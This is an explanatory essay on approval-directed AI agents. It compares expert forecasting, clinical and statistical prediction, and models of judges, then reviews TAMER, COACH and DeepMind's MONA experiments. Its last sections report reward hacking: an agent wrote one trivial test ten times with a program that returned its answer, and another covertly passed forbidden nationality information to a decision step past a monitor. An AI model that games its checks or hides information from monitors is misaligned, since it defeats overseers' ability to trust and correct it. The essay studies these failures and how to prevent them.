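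Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, tested the same skill with measured results instead of reviews. They took pairs of competing methods from conference papers, such as two ways of getting a chatbot to break its rules, and asked which would score better on a set of benchmarks. On questions about language processing, 25 human experts were right 48.9% of the time, slightly worse than chance. Wen and colleagues also trained a language model on 6,000 earlier pairs and let it search for related papers. It was right 64.4% of the time.

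The bell-curve formula makes these accuracies comparable with those for policies.

| Who judged | Picked the better of two | Implied share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| One academic, on policies | 65% | 45% |
| Average of 30 academics, on policies | 86% | 90% |
| Experts, on language-processing research | 48.9% | about 0 |
| Trained model, on the same research | 64.4% | 44% |

An agent that followed the experts' approval would do no better than one that chose its research at random. The experts may have had an unusually difficult task, since authors rarely publish a comparison whose result was obvious beforehand. The trained model predicted 77% of the full set of 1,585 test pairs correctly. It also predicted 63.6% correctly on unpublished ideas, so its accuracy didn't come only from memorized papers. Untrained models, including OpenAI's o3, did no better than chance even with the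 same search tool, so the trained model's skill came mainly from training on thousands of results, far more than any human researcher sees in a career.

### Acting again before the first effect arrives

Trials compare taking an action with not taking it, but an overseer of a working agent has to rate a stream of actions, many of them taken before the effects of earlier ones have appeared. Psychologists and management researchers have studied this problem with simulations.

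In the beer distribution game, four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Every week each player decides how much beer to order from the next one up the chain, and deliveries take several weeks. Holding a case in stock costs $0.50 a week, and failing to fill an order for one costs $1.00. Customer demand changes only once, rising from 4 cases a week to 8 in the fifth week.

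John Sterman, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reported in 1989 that teams ran up costs about ten times as high as a good ordering rule would have. Players first ran out of beer, ordered far too much, and then sat on large stocks for weeks. The swings grew larger with each step up the chain. Sterman found that a simple equation described most players' orders well:

order = expected sales + α × (target − stock − β × beer on order).

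Here α is how quickly the player tries to close a gap, and β is the fraction of the beer already on its way that the player takes into account. The average β was about a third.

Suppose a shop is 10 cases short, delivery takes four weeks, and its normal orders cover its normal sales. The manager tries to close the gap at once. With a β of 1, the manager orders 10 extra cases and then stops. With a β of 0, the manager still sees a shortage of 10 each week and orders 10 extra cases each time, or 40 over the four weeks. With a β of 0.34, the extra orders are 10, 6.6, 4.4 and 2.9 cases, or about 24 in all.

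Many of Sterman's players blamed customers afterwards and believed that demand had fluctuated as wildly as their own orders. People who mistake the cause of a problem in this way are unlikely to fix it.

An overseer could make the same mistake through ratings. If the shelves are empty and the agent proposes ordering 10 more cases each week, the overseer may rate each order highly. The agent may know that 30 cases are already coming, but that won't stop it from ordering more unless the overseer would take them into account. Evidence suggests that showing the overseer a list of pending actions would help only in part. Croson and Donohue (2006) let players see the stocks held along the whole chain, which made the swings smaller but did not end them.

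Practice helps less than one might expect. Paich and Sterman (1993) had people repeatedly manage a simulated new product from launch until the market was full. Their average results improved, but complicated feedback between their decisions and the market hurt their results as much after practice as before. They therefore seem to have learned better habits for that game without understanding how it worked.

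The German psychologist Dietrich Dörner found similar behaviour in a simpler task. Participants had to keep a cold store at a set temperature by turning a dial, and the temperature responded only after a delay. Many turned the dial further when nothing happened, overshot, and then turned it too far back. Some invented strange theories about how the dial worked.

In another of Dörner's experiments, people governed Tanaland, an imaginary region in Africa, with almost unlimited power. They typically improved medical care and the food supply, and life got better for some years. But the combination of these measures led the population to outgrow the food, and famine followed. Each measure looked good on its own, so an overseer rating them one at a time would probably have approved of them all.

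These simulations have artificial stakes, and the participants were new to the systems they controlled. A real brewer knows how long deliveries take and has a career to lose. But researchers know exactly what a good player could have achieved, and they can change a single feature and run the game again. Diehl and Sterman did this in 1995 and found that performance got worse as they lengthened the delays. Researchers can't rerun a ten-year aid programme in this way. Trials have real consequences, but few run long enough to test long-range foresight, and forecasters in them never have to deal with the consequences of one decision while making the next.

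For an AI agent, the relevant length of a delay is the number of actions it can take before the effect appears. A brewer who orders weekly makes four decisions while waiting four weeks for a delivery. An agent that acts once a second can take 3,600 actions during a one-hour delay, and its overseer would have to keep track of all of them.

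## Clinical judgment, statistical rules and models of the judge

An overseer can't rate thousands of actions an hour, so an approval-directed agent has to rely on a learned prediction of the overseer's ratings. Psychologists have studied similar replacements for expert judgment since the 1950s. They have fitted formulas to outcomes, such as which patients recovered, and to an expert's past judgments. The second kind of formula predicts the expert's judgments, roughly as Arthur predicts Hugh's.

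### Meehl's comparison

In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl published a book on two ways of making a prediction from the same information. Suppose a parole board has a file with a prisoner's age, past convictions and conduct in prison. An experienced official can read the file and estimate whether the prisoner will reoffend, or a clerk can give each fact a fixed number of points, based on what earlier prisoners went on to do, and add them up. Researchers then check whose predictions were right. Grove and Meehl call the official's method clinical and the clerk's mechanical in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*.

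Meehl found about 20 such studies, and the mechanical method did as well or better in essentially all of them. *Implementation of algorithms in pattern & impression evidence*, a review written for forensic scientists, reports that their subjects included academic performance and parole violations. It also quotes the psychologist Daniel Kahneman as saying that clinical psychologists received Meehl's book with "hostility and disbelief".

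Later reviews reached much the same conclusion with far more data. Grove and Meehl drew on 136 studies and found that the mechanical method was almost always at least as accurate as the clinical one. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) put its average advantage at about 10%. The mechanical method did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. Most of the rest were near ties, and clinicians did clearly better in only a few. Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, mention a review of counselling tasks by Ægisdóttir and colleagues that came to a similar conclusion. In the most rigorous studies of mental health practitioners, statistical methods were about 13% more accurate.

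The clinicians had the relevant facts, so their errors came mostly from how they combined them. This may help to explain why extra information helped Bernard and Schoenegger's forecasters so little. Giving Hugh more information won't improve his ratings much if he is bad at weighing the facts he already has.

Formulas also have limits, especially for rare events. *Meta-analysis of the strength of exploratory suicide prediction models* cites a synthesis of 17 models that classified patients accurately overall but could barely predict a future suicide. Suppose 1 patient in 1,000 will die by suicide, and a formula flags 80% of those patients and 10% of the others. Among 100,000 patients, it flags 80 who will die by suicide and 9,990 who won't, so fewer than 1% of its warnings are correct. A formula for predicting rare disasters caused by an AI agent would have the same problem, and there would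 be few past disasters to base it on.

Many studies also don't test their formulas on a separate group of patients. *Externally validated clinical prediction models for estimating treatment outcomes*, a review of models in psychiatry, cites two earlier reviews in which only 20% and 30% of studies had done so.

### How long a patient will live

Doctors often have to predict how long a dying patient will live, and researchers can easily check the prediction. In *Extent and determinants of error in doctors' prognoses in terminally ill patients*, Christakis and Lamont (2000) followed patients who entered five hospice programmes in Chicago in 1996. They phoned each patient's referring doctor and asked for a best guess of the survival time. The doctors had no need to soften their answers because they were talking to researchers, not patients. The final analysis covered 343 doctors and 468 patients.

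Half of the patients died within 24 days. Christakis and Lamont counted a prediction as accurate if the patient lived between 0.67 and 1.33 times as long as the doctor had said. By that standard 20% of the predictions were accurate, 63% were too optimistic and 17% were too pessimistic. When they accepted anything from half to twice the predicted time, the accurate share rose only to 34%.

On average, predicted survival was 5.3 times actual survival. Patients who died within days strongly influence that average, since a guess of 30 days for someone who lives for two is wrong by a factor of 15. *A Systematic Review of Predictions of Survival in Palliative Care* gives the median prediction in the Chicago study as 77 days, about three times the median survival.

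The longest predictions were also the most inflated. When doctors predicted that a patient would live 30 days or less, they overestimated survival by 192% on average, and when they predicted more than 180 days, by 1,872%. The optimizer's curse would lead one to expect this pattern. An agent that used the longest predictions to choose patients for a treatment that takes six months to work would pick many who had only weeks to live.

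The quarter of doctors with the most years of practice were the most accurate, but doctors were more likely to be wrong the longer they had known the patient. Christakis and Lamont suggest asking for a second opinion from an experienced doctor who is less personally invested in the patient. An overseer who has spent years on a project may need a second opinion for the same reason.

Doctors do not always overestimate how long patients will live. The systematic review covers 17 studies that asked clinicians to predict survival as a length of time. The median prediction was too long in thirteen comparisons and too short in five, with errors ranging from 86 days too short to 93 days too long.

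Clinicians also do better when researchers ask them for probabilities. In *The accuracy of clinician predictions of survival*, Stone, Chu and colleagues (2022) asked doctors and nurses for the probability that each of 1,833 patients with incurable cancer in England and Wales would still be alive after a given number of days. The table shows the doctors' results alongside the Brier score of someone who knew the overall survival rate and gave it for every patient. Lower scores are better.

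| Days ahead | Doctors' average forecast of survival | Patients who survived | Doctors' Brier score | Score from the overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 83.2% | 86.3% | 0.070 | 0.118 |
| 30 | 58.2% | 60.3% | 0.169 | 0.239 |
| 60 | 43.1% | 43.2% | 0.183 | 0.245 |

The doctors showed almost no optimism at any point, but their ability to tell patients apart declined over longer periods. Their score was 41% better than the score from using the overall rate at one week, but only 25% better at 60 days. They also missed most of the imminent deaths, predicting only 94 of the 251 that occurred within a week.

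Stockler, Tattersall and colleagues (2005), in *Disarming the guarded prognosis*, studied predictions over a longer period, for 102 patients with a median survival of 12 months. They asked cancer specialists how long the worst-off 10%, the middle patient and the best-off 10% of a group of similar patients would live. These estimates were well calibrated too. Thinking about a group may have kept the specialists from being too hopeful about a particular patient. But the wording of the question may not fully explain the good calibration, because the studies differ in other ways. Most of the British doctors were palliative care specialists who had known the patient for less than a week.

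### Cancer drugs approved on early signs

Since 1992, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has been able to approve a drug for a serious disease before anyone knows whether it helps patients live longer or better. This "accelerated approval" relies on a surrogate marker, an early measurement such as tumour shrinkage that experts consider reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients. The manufacturer must then run further trials to confirm that benefit. As with non-myopic approval, experts judge now whether something will help in the long run.

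Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024), in *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval*, examined 46 accelerated approvals from 2013 to 2017, each for one drug against one type of cancer. Twenty (43%) had led to a confirmed improvement in survival or quality of life. Manufacturers or regulators had withdrawn ten, and seven were still awaiting confirmation after a median of 6.3 years. If all seven succeeded, the share would rise to 59%. However, *Fewer Than Half of Accelerated Approval Drugs Showed Clinical Benefit*, a 2024 release from the American Association for Cancer Research, notes that a statistically detectable improvement can be too small to matter to patients. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines*, which covers 1992 to 2022, reports a significant effect on survival in 34 of 102 confirmatory trials.

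The FDA's experts may have judged well despite a success rate of 43%, because their decisions affected people with few other options, for whom a gamble can be worth taking at less than even odds. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) estimates the results for older Americans insured by Medicare. Some 179,000 of them received drugs under 90 accelerated approvals between 2012 and 2020, and 45% received a drug that extended survival for their type of cancer. Together they gained about 76,000 years of life, at an extra cost of $20.1 billion. Three of the approvals accounted for 68% of the gain. An overseer who insisted on proof of longer survival would have avoided most of the useless treatments, but would also have delayed those three.

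The later checks are more troubling, because waiting for consequences improves approval only if the people approving then judge by those consequences, and the FDA did not always do so. It converted 29 of Liu and colleagues' 46 approvals to regular ones, although only 20 had shown a benefit in survival or quality of life, so at least nine drugs passed the second check without showing either. Among all 48 conversions between 2013 and 2023, 19 rested on overall survival and 21 on another surrogate, how long patients lived before their cancer got worse. One drug gained regular approval despite a failed confirmatory trial.

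### When experience improves intuition

Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors of judgment, while the psychologist Gary Klein had studied firefighters and nurses who made good decisions in seconds. In 2009 they published a joint paper in which they agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The expert's surroundings must be regular enough that the available clues indicate what will happen. The expert also needs long practice, with prompt and clear feedback, to learn what the clues mean. They warned that an expert's confidence is not good evidence that either condition holds.

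People who judge long-run consequences rarely get prompt feedback, and conditions may have changed by the time it arrives. A weather forecaster can predict each day whether it will rain and see the result the next day, which gives more than 10,000 results in 30 years. A manager who approves one ten-year project a year would see about 20 results in the same time, each for a decision made ten years earlier, perhaps under different laws, prices and technology.

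Even prompt feedback on outcomes may not be enough to improve people's judgment. *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) combined results from five decades of experiments in which people predicted something from a set of clues. In 186 of the tasks, people could learn over an average of about 100 trials. They did improve, but Karelaia and Hogarth found no evidence that telling them the outcomes helped. Telling them how the clues were related to the outcomes did help.

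One likely reason is that people learn little from a single outcome when luck plays a part. A sound project can fail because a supplier goes bankrupt, and a reckless one can succeed. An overseer might learn little from watching 20 projects finish, and more from a table showing that projects with inexperienced managers ran late twice as often as others. But making the table would require data from many finished projects.

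### Replacing the judge with a model of the judge

Fitting a formula to outcomes requires a record of them. Goldberg (1970), in *Man versus Model of Man*, tested a way to improve an expert's judgments without such a record. He observed that boredom, fatigue, illness and distraction lead a clinician to judge the same case differently on different days. These fluctuations can only reduce accuracy, so he tried to separate them from the clinician's underlying method.

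To build a model of a judge, a researcher describes many cases using the same numerical measures and records the judge's rating of each case. Regression then finds the weights that best reproduce those ratings. Anyone can apply the model to a new case by multiplying each measure by its weight and adding the results. The model uses no data on outcomes, and in that respect it resembles the reward model in RLHF.

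Goldberg used judgments that Meehl had collected from 29 clinical psychologists. They had rated how likely each of 861 psychiatric patients was to be psychotic rather than neurotic, based on the patient's 11 personality test scores. Psychologists of the time believed that the diagnosis depended on complicated patterns among the scores, which should have put a simple weighted sum at a disadvantage. Goldberg measured accuracy as the correlation with the patients' existing diagnoses.

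| Source of the prediction | Correlation with the diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Typical psychologist | 0.28 |
| Typical model of a psychologist | 0.31 |
| Model of the 29 psychologists' average rating | 0.33 |
| Average rating of the 29 psychologists | 0.35 |
| Most accurate psychologist | 0.39 |
| Formula fitted to the diagnoses | 0.46 |

The models of 25 of the 29 psychologists were more accurate than the psychologists themselves. The models' advantage also held on cases that hadn't been used to fit them. When Goldberg fitted the models to half of the cases and tested them on the other half, they were more accurate than the psychologists in 86% of the comparisons. When he used only a tenth of the cases for fitting, the figure was 72%.

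Having too few ratings can nearly eliminate a model's advantage over the judge. When Goldberg used all 200 patients from one of the clinics, every model was more accurate than its psychologist. With only 33 cases to estimate 11 weights, the models were more accurate in 62% of the comparisons, and their average advantage was only 0.01.

An equation that psychologists had worked out a few years earlier explains why the models won. It splits a judge's accuracy into two parts:

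accuracy = G · Rₑ · Rₛ + C · √(1 − Rₑ²) · √(1 − Rₛ²).

- G is the match between the judge's weights and the best possible weights, measured as the correlation between the predictions they give.
- Rₑ is the accuracy of the best weighted sum of the available facts.
- Rₛ is the judge's consistency, meaning the correlation between the judge's ratings and the model of the judge.
- C measures whether the judge departs from the model in the right direction, for example by spotting a pattern that no weighted sum can capture.

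The model of the judge is perfectly consistent, so its accuracy is G · Rₑ. For Goldberg's typical psychologist, G was 0.68, Rₑ was 0.46, Rₛ was 0.77 and C was 0.08. The model's accuracy is therefore 0.68 × 0.46, or 0.31. Imperfect consistency reduces this to 0.24 for the psychologist, and useful departures from the model add back about 0.05. The psychologists noticed a little that their models missed, but they lost more accuracy through inconsistency than they gained from it.

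### Why removing noise can also make choices worse

A model of a judge can remove the judge's random errors while keeping the systematic ones. Suppose Hugh rates road repairs by giving two points for each unit of speed and one for each unit of durability, but the town would be better off with the opposite weights. His mood also adds or subtracts two points from each rating, with equal probability. A model fitted to hundreds of his past ratings would average out the moods and recover his weights of two and one.

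| Repair | Speed | Durability | Hugh's rating without moods | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 4 | 10 | 11 |
| B | 2 | 4 | 8 | 10 |
| C | 5 | 1 | 11 | 7 |

If the choice is between A and B, Hugh usually prefers A, which is correct. But a quarter of the time he is in a bad mood when he rates A and a good mood when he rates B, and he chooses B. An agent that uses the model always chooses A, so it does better than Hugh.

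If the choice is between A and C, Hugh's weights favour C, which is much worse. A quarter of the time his moods lead him to choose A instead, so the average true value of his choices is 8. The agent always chooses C, which has a true value of 7. The town does worse with the agent here because Hugh's inconsistency sometimes kept him from acting on his mistaken weights.

An agent acting on predicted approval can therefore avoid a rater's random errors, but not the rater's bias or ignorance. In 1965 the educational psychologists Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser warned, in a passage Goldberg later quoted, that a formula built from several judges' ratings will repeat any misconception the judges share.

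In Goldberg's study, modelling a typical psychologist raised the correlation with the diagnoses from 0.28 to 0.31. Averaging all 29 psychologists raised it to 0.35, because averaging removes individual quirks as well as moods. Modelling that average didn't help, presumably because little noise was left to remove. A formula fitted to the diagnoses themselves reached 0.46, and this further gain was larger than either of the earlier ones. An approval-directed agent that predicted a large panel's ratings very well would still fall short of one fitted to actual outcomes.

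### How much the models gain

Goldberg studied a single task, but later reviews cover many more. Karelaia and Hogarth used data from 78 papers, with almost 320,000 judgments in 259 task settings (249 in the version published in 2008). On average, people's judgments correlated 0.55 with the truth, and models of those people correlated 0.64. Under the bell-curve assumptions used earlier for policy forecasts, a greedy agent would get 64% of the possible gain by following the models and 55% by following the people.

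Those figures may overstate how well the models do. Karelaia and Hogarth calculated the models' accuracy from the equation, and acknowledge that only new cases can really test it. Most of their tasks were also laboratory exercises. Kaufmann and Wittmann included only tasks that resemble real decisions and excluded those in which people received feedback. They found 52 such tasks with 1,110 models, and the models' average advantage was 0.07. It was 0.12 for novices but only 0.03 for experts, small enough that it could easily be zero.

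The results varied widely around the averages. Models were far more accurate than eight students who tried to guess other students' attitudes from interviews, but less accurate than clinical experts who estimated people's intelligence from inkblot tests. They were about as accurate as weather forecasters predicting temperature and rainfall, as one would expect if daily feedback had already made the forecasters consistent. An agent could remove little noise from the judgments of an overseer with that much practice.

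A modern reward model is also much more flexible than a weighted sum, which discards anything complicated in a judge's method, whether a valuable exception or a superstition. A large neural network trained on enough ratings can reproduce both. It should still average out the rater's moods, but it will copy a complicated prejudice that Goldberg's formulas would have missed.

### Information outside the file

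Clinicians have long objected that they know things no formula includes. Meehl himself imagined a formula that predicts from a man's habits that he will go to the cinema tonight. Anyone who knows the man has just broken his leg will make a better prediction.

Most of the studies can't test this objection, because they give the person and the formula the same written file. Karelaia and Hogarth's data suggest that it has some merit. In tasks with more than three clues, people who had to find and assess the clues themselves reached an average correlation of 0.62, compared with 0.46 for people who were given them. The models' advantage was also smaller when people gathered their own information. The comparison is only suggestive, because the tasks and the people differed, but it fits the idea that people notice useful things that researchers don't record.

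An approval-directed agent can lose this information if it predicts ratings from written descriptions. Suppose Hugh visits building sites before he approves the next stage of work, and sometimes refuses because he smells gas, which the written reports never mention. A model trained on the reports and his decisions will treat those refusals as random noise. It will then approve work at the next site with a leak, although Hugh would have refused if he had gone there.

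Apparent noise in a rater's record can include good judgments based on facts the agent doesn't have. A designer can check for this by asking raters to explain the ratings that the model predicts worst. If they mention something concrete, the agent needs to be able to observe it.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

Another objection concerns the outcomes researchers use to decide who was right. Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1993), in *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction*, begin with Pennsylvania's parole board, which considers many prisoners for release after half of their maximum sentence. Researchers can find out whether a released prisoner reoffends, but nobody learns what a prisoner who was refused parole would have done.

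This can make a formula look better than it is. Suppose 100 prisoners have identical files. In interviews, 20 of them make threats, so the board keeps them in prison and releases the other 80, of whom 8 reoffend. A formula fitted to these records will give prisoners with such files a 10% risk, and the state may decide to release all of them. If half of the 20 who made threats would have reoffended, the true rate is 18%, but the records can't show this because those 20 were never released.

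The objection applies to some of the evidence more than to the rest. Goldberg had a diagnosis for every patient, regardless of what the 29 psychologists thought, although the sample included only patients with clear diagnoses. Christakis and Lamont learned the dates of nearly all the deaths, but they had to leave out 117 patients who died before the researchers heard of them or reached the doctor. Doctors had probably overestimated many of those patients' survival too. The record of accelerated approval has a larger gap, because it leaves out drugs that the FDA turned down but that might have worked.

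An approval-directed agent produces the same gap through its own choices, since it carries out only the action with the highest rating. If the overseer approves a bad supplier, late deliveries will eventually reveal the mistake, but if the overseer wrongly distrusts a good one, the agent never orders from it and the overseer never finds out. Experience can therefore correct ratings that are too high much more easily than ratings that are too low, and a model trained on those ratings will learn the same mistaken distrust. The agent could sometimes try a lower-rated action, such as placing a small order with the distrusted supplier, which is reasonable for office supplies but not for actions that the overseer rejected as dangerous.

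## Agents trained in experiments to act on approval

Goldberg's formulas predicted a psychologist's judgments, but nothing acted on the predictions. In 2009, five years before Christiano's proposal, the computer scientists Knox and Stone at the University of Texas at Austin published *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*. It describes agents that learned to predict a trainer's approval and took the action with the highest predicted approval. Knox and Stone named the method TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement).

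### Training by praise and criticism

A trainer watches a TAMER agent on a screen and presses one key for praise and another for criticism. After each press, the program adjusts a model that predicts the trainer's signal for any action in any situation. The agent chooses the action with the highest predicted signal and ignores any signals that might come later. If the trainer presses nothing, the model does not change, because the trainer may just have stopped paying attention.

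It makes sense for an agent to ignore later signals only if its trainer looks ahead. An agent that learns from a game's score has to work out which of many earlier moves earned the points. Knox and Stone argued that a person who understands the game can consider a move's long-term effects and judge it within moments. The agent then needs to learn only which moves the person likes.

They tested this first on Tetris, in which a player stacks falling blocks and clears lines by filling them. Nine people trained agents, and by the third game the agents cleared about 66 lines on average. Most programs that learned from the score alone had cleared almost none by that point. But two of those programs averaged 586,103 and 348,895 lines after 3,000 and 5,000 games. Most of the human trainers had stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could improve their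 agents further.

The agents learned quickly from approval but performed far worse than the best programs. The trainers' limited foresight probably explains only part of that gap. The agents also predicted approval with a simple weighted sum, which may have been too crude to capture everything the trainers knew.

The second test was a simulated car stuck between two hills. The car has to rock back and forth to build speed, so a good trainer must sometimes praise it for driving away from the goal. Nineteen people trained agents on this task. For the first five attempts, the agents did better on average than two versions of a standard reinforcement learning program, and after that the better version caught up. The agents of the five best trainers stayed ahead of both versions, while those of the five worst trainers ended up somewhat behind the better version. Trainers without a background in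 computer science did at least as well as the others.

In both games a trainer could see within seconds or minutes whether a move had worked. Knox and Stone left tasks with delayed results to future work.

### Why adding up approval can go wrong

Ordinary reinforcement learning would have the agent maximize the total approval it expects over time. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2012), Knox and Stone asked how much weight an agent should give to future approval. They noticed that nearly all earlier systems trained by people had used discount factors of 0.9 or less, lower than usual for programmed rewards, and that nobody had remarked on it.

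They start their explanation by noting that people are generous with praise. They checked the records of 46 trainers from earlier experiments and found that 45 had given more praise than criticism in total, while the other had given equal amounts. Even the eight Tetris trainers whose agents couldn't clear ten lines a game had mostly given praise.

Suppose a robot is one step from an exit, and its trainer gives it 1 point for every step towards the exit and nothing for a step away. Leaving earns 1 point and ends the session. Stepping away and back again, over and over, earns 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on. With a discount factor of γ, this loop is worth

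γ + γ³ + γ⁵ + … = γ / (1 − γ²).

At γ = 0.99 that comes to about 50 points, so the robot would leave only if the trainer gave more than that for the last step. Without discounting, no finite reward would be enough. The robot leaves for its 1 point only if γ is below about 0.62. Knox and Stone call such loops "positive circuits".

Knox and Stone modeled the approval given by each of the 19 people who had trained the car, then had new agents maximize total approval under each model at different discount factors. At γ = 1, the car failed to reach the goal in the time allowed, the worst possible result, under all 19 models. At γ = 0.99, it failed under 18. Under every model, the agent that failed at γ = 1 received more total approval than the greedy agent.

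The trainers in that test had originally taught a greedy agent and might have given different signals to a far-sighted one. So in a second experiment, 42 people each trained a robot in a small maze, using one of five discount factors from the start. The higher the discount factor, the fewer robots learned to reach the goal reliably. The groups had only seven to ten people each. The difference between discount factors of 0 and 0.7 could easily be chance, but the difference between 0 and 1 is very unlikely to be chance. For 35 of the 42 people, the model of their approval contained at least one positive circuit. One trainer in the 0.9 group complained that the robot hardly responded to praise and that only punishment worked.

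This is the same fault as in the payments example, where the agent added up ratings that already contained forecasts. Ngo's formula would remove it here too. With γ at 0.99, the robot's step away from the exit would earn 0 − 0.99 = −0.99, and the step back would earn 1 − 0.99 = 0.01. The loop would then lose points, so the robot would leave.

Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, found another way to make far-sighted training work. They put the robot back at the start after each success and let it count the approval it would earn on the next trip, so reaching the goal no longer ended the approval. Nearly all the trainers now succeeded at γ = 0.99, which Knox and Stone describe as the first consistent success with far-sighted learning from live human approval.

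Those robots had also learned where the goal was, not just which moves were approved, so they coped better with changes to the maze and with squares they had rarely visited. A greedy agent needs guidance for each situation, which forces the trainer to "micromanage" it. This is a drawback of relying on the overseer for all the foresight, even when the overseer judges every move correctly.

However, the far-sighted method recalculated the value of every square about 40 times between moves, which is impossible in a large task. When Knox and Stone used a method that mostly updated nearby squares, performance dropped. They recommended greedy agents for practical use at the time, though they expected far-sighted ones to eventually achieve more.

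Greedy agents do badly if the feedback doesn't reflect the later effects of their actions. In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021), a TAMER agent did poorly on a simulated grid of 100 squares when the feedback was plain reward, while a standard far-sighted learner did well. A greedy agent can't find its way to a distant goal if it gets no feedback until it arrives.

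### People rate improvement

A TAMER agent also needs the trainer to judge an action by a steady standard. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, tested whether people do this. They asked online workers to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square as quickly as possible without stepping on green ones. The workers rated every step on a scale from −50 (a mild electric shock) to 50 (praise and treats).

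The researchers programmed all three of the dog's trips. On the first two, the dog walked straight through the green squares, took a needlessly long detour around them, or took the shortest permitted route, depending on the worker's group. On the third, the dog took the long detour in every group. The table shows how each group rated the first step of that trip.

| What the dog had done before | Average rating | Median rating |
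|---|---|---|
| Walked through the green squares | 9.8 | 24 |
| Taken the detour | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Taken the shortest permitted route | −10.8 | −18 |

People tended to reward the detour if it was an improvement and punish it if it wasn't. MacGlashan and colleagues suggest that human feedback resembles what reinforcement learning researchers call the advantage,

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s),

where Q is the action value and V is the value of carrying on as usual.

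This needn't mislead a greedy agent at any one moment, because V is the same for every action in a given situation and doesn't affect how the actions rank. Problems arise when a model combines ratings given at different times. Suppose a trainer gives the detour 24 points while the dog is still trampling the green squares. Weeks later the dog almost always takes the shortest route, and the trainer gives that only 5 points because it is now routine. A model that averages all the old ratings will send the dog back to the detour.

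Knox and Stone had guessed in 2009 that trainers would raise their standards, and TAMER's model adapts to new signals. But MacGlashan and colleagues found a case where adapting made the behavior worse. They taught a wheeled robot to stay still near a ball by praising it many times in quick succession, and then taught it to drive forward when it saw only a cylinder. With both objects in view, the robot correctly stayed still, but when they praised it once for this, it drove forward. The single signal of praise was weaker than the earlier burst, so the model lowered its score for staying still below its score for driving.

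Their own method, COACH, makes the robot's recent action more likely after any praise and less likely after any criticism. The robot learned five behaviours with COACH, each in under two minutes, but only the three simpler ones with TAMER. This comparison is fairly weak evidence, since the only trainer was one of the researchers, who used techniques that suit COACH.

Christiano's Hugh avoids this problem if he rates all the available actions afresh by one standard, but a developer who trains an agent on years of stored ratings doesn't have that protection. The developer could ask raters to compare actions directly, or record with each rating what the agent usually did at that time.

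### How MONA combines a short horizon with long-range approval

TAMER's designers wanted to know whether people could teach a greedy agent. Farquhar and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, wanted to know whether greedy training would stop an agent from learning multi-step reward hacking that its overseer can't detect. In situation s, a MONA agent learns to take the action a with the highest

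rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a).

The first term is the immediate reward and the second is the overseer's non-myopic approval.

The change to the training program is small. The program runs the agent through a task and records what it does, as in ordinary reinforcement learning. It then cuts the record into single steps and treats each one as a complete task with its own score, so no step gets credit for anything that happens after it. Finally, it makes high-scoring steps more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

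The approval can come from a written rule, people, a model of people's preferences or another AI system. Judging can happen offline, so the overseer can take much longer to judge an action than the agent took to choose it, and could even do a whole research project to rate one action. Overseers may use everything they know about how such actions usually turn out, but they should not use the actual result of the action they are rating.

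Many developers already rate the separate steps of a model's work, such as the lines of a mathematical proof. This practice, called process supervision, can closely resemble MONA, but the two use the ratings differently. If a task has two steps with scores r₁ and r₂, ordinary training (without discounting) credits the first step with r₁ + r₂, while MONA credits it with r₁ alone. Ordinary training therefore teaches the agent to take first steps that look acceptable and also make the second score easier to get, whether or not the overseer would approve of how they do so.

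The designer has to define steps small enough for the overseer to judge, because MONA doesn't prevent single-step hacks. Letting the agent optimize over a few steps instead of one usually makes it more capable but increases the risk of multi-step hacks.

### Writing the tests and then the code

In the first of three experiments, Farquhar and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model much weaker than current ones, solve small programming problems. In step one it wrote ten tests, each with an input and the expected output, and in step two it wrote a program. A second copy of the model, which did not learn, checked whether each test was valid and correct, but not whether the tests covered the problem. The program's score was the share of the agent's own tests that it passed, minus a small penalty for length. That score counted ten times as much as the score for the tests.

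After about 500 rounds of training, the ordinarily trained agent was cheating. For a problem about sorting a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using an already sorted list, and then wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. A program that really sorted the list would also have passed, but it would have lost 0.016 points for being eight characters longer. Later, for most problems, the agent repeated one test ten times and wrote a program that always gave that test's answer.

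The MONA agent's tests and programs were scored in the same way as the cheating agent's. But it got no credit in step one for making step two easier, so ten copies of a trivial test would have earned it no more in that step than ten varied ones. Farquhar and colleagues confirmed that it tried multi-step hacks during training, but its training didn't reinforce them. It ended with lower scores than the cheating agent but did much better on a separate set of good tests.

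The result is convincing evidence about incentives, since the two agents differed only in how credit was assigned. It is weaker evidence about practical performance. Gemini was already good at such problems, so the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer to give it room to improve. And a MONA agent could still have cheated within step two by writing a program that looked up the expected answers one by one.

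### Deciding on loans

The second experiment used the loan-review task. The model had to summarize each application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject the loan using only that summary. Another copy of the model read each summary and subtracted points for any reference to nationality. The researchers had invented the applications so that the "correct" decision matched the applicant's nationality every time but matched their finances only 70% of the time.

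A correct decision earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1, so an agent that judged by finances alone could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The ordinarily trained agent scored higher, which meant it was covertly passing on the forbidden information, although the monitor detected almost nothing to penalize. When the researchers swapped only the nationalities, its score fell sharply. The MONA agent scored about 0.4, and swapping the nationalities did not change its score.

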